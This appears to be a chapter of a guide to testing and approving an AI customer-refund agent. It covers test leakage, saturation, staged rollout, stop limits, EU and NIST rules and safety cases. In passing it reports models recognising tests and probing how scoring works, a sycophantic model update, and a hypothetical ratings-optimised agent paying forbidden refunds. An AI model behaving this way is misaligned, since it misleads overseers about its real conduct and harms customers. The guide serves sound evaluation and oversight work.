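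Test tasks can also leak inside a company. Suppose an engineer copies 30 failed test conversations into the refund agent's instructions as examples of what to do. The agent's score on the old tasks might rise from 91% to 99%, while its score on new ones rises only to 92% (illustrative figures). Writing 30 new tasks every few months and comparing the agent's scores on old and new tasks would expose the problem.

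The Slay the Spire benchmark also shows saturation, where systems score so highly that a test can no longer separate them. In six months, the leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Epoch AI could still compare them at the hardest setting, where the best model won 20% of runs. METR has a similar problem with harder work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities a model needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

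Saturation matters for safety as well as for rankings. An agent that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.1% of the time can both pass every task in a 100-task test. More tasks or harder ones would separate them.

A measure can also lose its value when people start to optimise for it. User ratings were a useful sign of quality for OpenAI until training gave them more influence over the model. If the shop chose between versions of its agent by customer ratings, it could end up with one that pays refunds the policy forbids, because customers rarely give a bad rating after getting a refund. The team should keep at least one measure that nobody tries to improve directly, and investigate whenever the main score rises while that one falls.

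Some models show signs of recognising tests (OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026), and some look for information about how the scoring works (METR's investigation of OpenAI agents, August 2026). A good score may then reflect how the model behaves under test more than how it treats customers. Live conversations are useful evidence here, and if a grader gives much better results in testing than in use, that is a reason to read the transcripts.

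### The case for testing anyway

These failures are not a good reason to skip the matrix. According to Anthropic, a team without evaluations has to wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has broken. When a better model comes out, such a team may spend weeks testing it by hand, while a competitor with evaluations can upgrade in days. Anthropic bases this on the experience of its own teams and customers, not a controlled comparison, but the reasoning is sound. OpenAI and Anthropic both missed serious faults despite extensive testing, and would presumably have missed more without it.

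Tests also helped resolve some of the same failures. In the April 2026 case, users noticed that Claude Code had become worse, but they couldn't have known that one line of its instructions was partly the cause. Anthropic found this by removing lines and rerunning its evaluations. In response to the failures, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and Anthropic began checking for stray characters.

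But a new row mainly protects against a failure that has already happened. A sycophancy test would not have caught the deleted files. The refund team can learn more from its failures by recording why the matrix missed each one. Suppose the shop has ten incidents in its first three months. In six, no row covered the behaviour; in two, the live system had an outdated policy document; and the other two were rare faults. Doubling the trials in every row might have caught one or two of the ten. The team would do better to spend its time reading live conversations and writing new rows.

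## What a deployment decision needs besides test results

When the repaired refund agent has passed all eight rows but no customer has used it yet, the recommendation under the release rule is to promote it. But the operations director knows that the matrix may lack a row for the failure that matters most, and that real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. The director still has to decide what the agent may do, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, who can accept it, how to protect customers, and how the shop can return to its old arrangement.

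### What approval adds to a passed matrix

An approval applies to a stated use and group of users. The shop tested refunds of up to $100, in English, for orders from its own website. If the sales team later connects the agent to orders from an online marketplace with a different refund policy, the old results are poor evidence that it will work there. Because the approval states which use it covers, the sales team has to ask before making that change.

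The director then has to work out the consequences of the pass rates. If the repaired agent again gets 98.4% of refunds right, it will get about 32 of 2,000 wrong each month. At $20 each, that costs $640, which is within the shop's budget of $1,200. The director can accept this loss for the shop, but a customer wrongly refused a $60 refund has not agreed to any risk, so she needs an easy way to have a person review the decision.

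Whoever accepts the risk needs the authority to pay for the consequences and to switch the agent off. The payments lead may have the authority to accept a cost of $640 a month, but not the risk of a privacy complaint or a week of bad publicity.

Live safeguards limit the damage if the tests were misleading. The shop could cap the agent's refunds at $4,000 a day and send any further requests that day to staff. With about 67 requests a day and an average refund of $40, the agent would rarely reach the cap. If a fault made it pay everyone who asked, the shop would lose at most $4,000 a day.

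Withdrawing the agent needs as much planning as launching it. Switching it off doesn't recover money it has already paid, and someone has to answer the customers who are waiting. At ten minutes each, 67 requests a day take about 11 hours of staff time. If the shop moves its support workers to other jobs in the first week, it can no longer go back to handling requests without the agent.

### Evidence from experts and live use

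Hands-on testing by experts comes first because it exposes no customers to the agent. OpenAI uses it to catch problems that automated tests and small user trials might miss. In the shop, two experienced support workers could spend a day playing awkward customers. They might notice that the agent blames the courier whenever a parcel is late, a fault that no row of the matrix covers. But two people can have only a few dozen conversations, and they know they are testing. The workers should write down their objections before they see the scores, and the director should answer each one in writing.

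The shop can then run the agent in shadow mode, alongside the live system but without letting it act. Staff continue to answer customers while the agent receives the same messages and drafts its own decisions, using a copy of the refund tool that records payments without making them. Suppose the agent handles 900 requests in two weeks and disagrees with staff on 54, and a reviewer finds that the agent was wrong in 21 of those cases, staff were wrong in 27, and the policy was unclear in six.

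On this evidence, the agent gets at least 2.3% of real requests wrong, compared with 1.6% in testing. The estimate for a full month rises from 32 wrong refunds to about 47, and their cost from $640 to about $930. The true figures could be higher, because the reviewer didn't look at cases where the agent and staff made the same mistake.

Shadow mode gives the agent real requests in their real proportions, but it is a poor test of conversation. The customer replies to the employee's questions, so the conversation soon differs from the one the agent would have had. Customers bear little risk, although the shop has to check that its privacy terms allow it to send their messages to the agent.

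Only a staged rollout shows how customers respond to the agent. The shop gives it a small share of requests, checks the results and then increases the share. GitHub similarly used its offline results to justify an online experiment, not a full release. If the shop assigns customers to the agent at random, it can compare the agent with staff. If the agent handled only evening requests, a difference in results might be due to the kind of people who write in the evening.

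A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300. On average, three customers will encounter it in those 300 conversations, whatever share of requests the agent handles. A smaller share limits how many more encounter it before the shop reacts. If staff need a week to recognise the problem, the agent will hold about 470 further conversations at full volume, but only about 90 if it handles a fifth of requests. But reaching 300 conversations takes about three weeks at a fifth of requests, compared with under five days at full volume.

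Each stage needs stop limits, which the director sets before it begins. One refund to a stranger should stop the rollout immediately. For ordinary mistakes, the shop needs a count, since it has already accepted an error rate of up to 3%. Suppose staff check every decision in a stage of 300 conversations and stop at the 15th wrong one:

| True share of wrong decisions | Chance that the stage stops |
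|---|---|
| 3% | 4% |
| 6% | 80% |
| 10% | Over 99% |

Any support worker on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only the director should be able to restart it. Even good stop limits catch only problems that the shop measures. For example, OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, and those users seemed to like it.

Monitoring continues after the last stage and can reveal later changes, such as a new kind of fraud. Anthropic lists its drawbacks: problems reach users before the team knows about them, the signals are noisy, and live conversations have no correct answers to grade against. If the share of conversations that the agent hands to staff falls from 12% to 4%, the agent may be handling more of them well, or it may be failing to hand over customers who need a person, and someone has to read transcripts to find out which.

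The shop could have staff grade 50 random conversations a week and raise an alarm if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, this rule would raise about one false alarm a year. If the rate jumps to 8%, the alarm has a 57% chance of going off in the first week and an 82% chance within two weeks.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But according to Anthropic, they are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. They also miss some failures almost entirely. Customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain, and those who believe a false statement about the policy don't know that they should. A button that lets customers ask for a person to review the agent's refusal would reach some of them, but it would also give staff more work.

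### What official texts require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. In the European Commission's current text, providers must also reduce the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to a level "judged to be acceptable". A system could therefore meet every test threshold and still fail the requirement on remaining risk.

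The article sets an order for reducing risk. Providers first remove or reduce it through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what they can't eliminate. They also give users information and, where appropriate, training. The article doesn't define an acceptable risk. The process is continuous and draws on new data from live use.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates but left the wording of Article 9 unchanged. It also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for some regulated products whose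 own safety laws offer equal or better protection.

Providers of high-risk systems will also need a written plan for monitoring them throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed rules apply.

A refund agent probably won't count as high-risk. But if the shop sells to customers in the EU, the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, generally require that people know they are talking to an AI system. None of the eight rows tests for this, so the director should check it separately.

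American guidance includes a similar distinction but is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing belongs to "measure". Under "manage", an organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. Under the framework, executives are responsible for decisions about deployment risk, and organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Organisations should also have a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so.

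NIST's *Manage*, a companion guide, recommends weighing risks against benefits and considering whether AI is the right solution. For the shop, the alternative is a two-day wait for a reply from staff. If most customers only want to know where their refund is, a tracking page might help them more than an agent, with much less risk.

On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0. A diagram published with the draft shows the same four functions. Version 1.0 remains the latest final text, but an organisation that copies its wording into internal rules should expect to revise them.

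### How frontier developers decide

Developers of the most capable models face a similar decision with more at stake, because a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The 2025 versions of three companies' frameworks for severe risks left the final decision to people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group made recommendations, company leaders accepted or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the decision to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a corporate governance body to approve the safety argument before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level.

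These frameworks mainly used scores to flag models for closer review. A high result on OpenAI's automated tests could lead to a deeper investigation, and Google DeepMind set alert thresholds that were meant to be triggered before a model reached a critical level. People then decided what the results meant and whether the safeguards were good enough.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the EU's code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue with development or deployment. They compare the risks with tiers that include a safety margin, and must submit a report on the model before releasing it.

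A company can also act on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. By that account, a rule that required an observed result would not yet have applied.

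Outside evidence makes Anthropic's account debatable. Five days earlier, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

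Assessors like METR have no product to launch, but they depend on the companies they assess for access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In the November assessment, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. OpenAI, which has made agreements with METR and three other assessors, can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

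The shop doesn't need embedded assessors, but it could ask someone with no stake in the launch, such as its accountant, to read the approval and a few failed transcripts.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers did.

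For the refund agent, the main claim might be that handling refunds of up to $100 will not cause unacceptable harm to customers or the shop. Four smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely pays the wrong person | No failures in 299 identity trials or 200 adversarial trials; the refund tool rejects unverified requests | A kind of fraud that the tests don't include |
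| No single fault can cost much | The $100 limit and the daily cap, both enforced by code | An engineer raises a limit |
| Staff will notice a serious fault within a day | Nightly checks, and a drill in which staff found a planted fault | A fault that leaves no trace in the logs |
| Staff can take over at once | The staff rota, and a drill in which they switched the agent off | Two support workers are on holiday |

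Only the first claim depends mainly on the matrix. The last could become false over a holiday weekend even if the agent's scores stayed the same. Setting out the argument this way exposes such assumptions and helps people who disagree identify the claim they doubt.

A written argument can also persuade people of something false. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A team that writes its argument after deciding to launch could easily make the same mistake.

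### When judgement excuses a failure

A team that can use its judgement to stop a system that passes its tests can just as easily use it to excuse one that fails. Suppose the shop has already paid for an advertising campaign about instant refunds, and the agent misses a threshold two days before the launch. Someone will point out that the customers were simulated and that the grader makes mistakes. Both points are true, but that person would probably not have raised them if the agent had passed.

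Deployment decisions usually combine fixed blocking rules with recorded exceptions, as the shop's release rule does. This gives the director more freedom to block a release than to allow one. The director can hold back a passing agent because of a tester's hunch, but can release one that misses a threshold only within limits set in advance, and can never release one that fails a hard gate. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o update by promising to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

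A hard gate blocks only the failures its tests cover, and a team under pressure can weaken it beforehand by choosing easier tasks or a more lenient definition of failure. Recording exceptions helps only if someone reads the records. Once a year, the shop could compare the exceptions it granted with the incidents that followed. If four of ten exceptions led to the problem that the failed row had indicated, the director has been too lenient.

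Blocking a release can also do harm. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than staff and replies in seconds, each month of delay means more wrong decisions and longer waits. The director should record the expected harm from waiting next to the expected harm from release. Harm from waiting may be a reason to change a badly chosen hard gate before the next round of tests, but it doesn't justify overriding one two days before a launch.

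### Changes that void an approval

An approval covers the system that the team tested, and most systems soon change. Under *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose as examples. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

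The shop can likewise decide in advance which changes its approval covers:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New product names or prices | The approval stands; the nightly regression tests continue |
| New model, instructions, tools or refund policy | The approval ends; the team runs the whole matrix and repeats the rollout |
| New group of customers, language or type of request | The shop needs a new approval, with new tasks |
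| A stop limit is reached, or a serious fault appears that no row covers | Staff take over while the team investigates and adds a test |
| Six months pass | The director reviews the approval, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The full rollout is worth repeating after every change to the instructions, because a single added line measurably lowered the quality of Claude Code in April 2026. A team that changes its instructions every week could group the changes into monthly releases.

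Singapore AISI suggests using test results to decide how often to reassess a system and when to escalate a problem. A row that the agent barely passed should get a larger weekly sample than one it passed easily.

### The refund agent's approval record

The director can put the whole decision on one page. This record is illustrative:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 1.4, with the model, instructions, tools and policy versions listed in the matrix |
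| Approved use | Refunds of up to $100 on orders from the shop's website, in English |
| Tested | All eight rows passed; two support workers spent a day testing by hand; 900 requests in shadow mode |
| Not tested | Photos, other languages, conversations that resume after a day, two customers sharing one account |
| Known grader error | The grader for faithful explanations misses about 10% of bad ones and fails 2% of good ones |
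| Objection | One tester saw the agent blame the courier for a late parcel. Staff will look for this in stages 1 and 2, and three cases stop the rollout |
| Remaining risks | About 47 wrong decisions a month, costing about $930; new kinds of fraud; customers who believe a wrong refusal |
| Accepted by | Operations director, 2 February |
| Live safeguards | Identity check enforced by the refund tool; daily cap of $4,000; a button that asks a person to review a refusal |
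| Stage 1 | 100 conversations with a fifth of customers; staff approve every refund before payment |
| Stage 2 | 300 conversations with a fifth of customers; the agent pays, and staff check every decision within a day |
| Stage 3 | Half of customers for a month; staff check 50 random conversations a week |
| Stage 4 | All customers, with the same weekly check |
| Stop limits | Any refund to a stranger or without an identity check; 15 wrong decisions in stage 2; four wrong in a weekly sample |
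| Way back | Any support worker can switch the agent off; two stay available until the end of stage 3, and the director must approve any later cut in cover |
| Approval ends if | The model, instructions, tools, policy, users or purpose change |
| Review date | 2 August, or after any stop |
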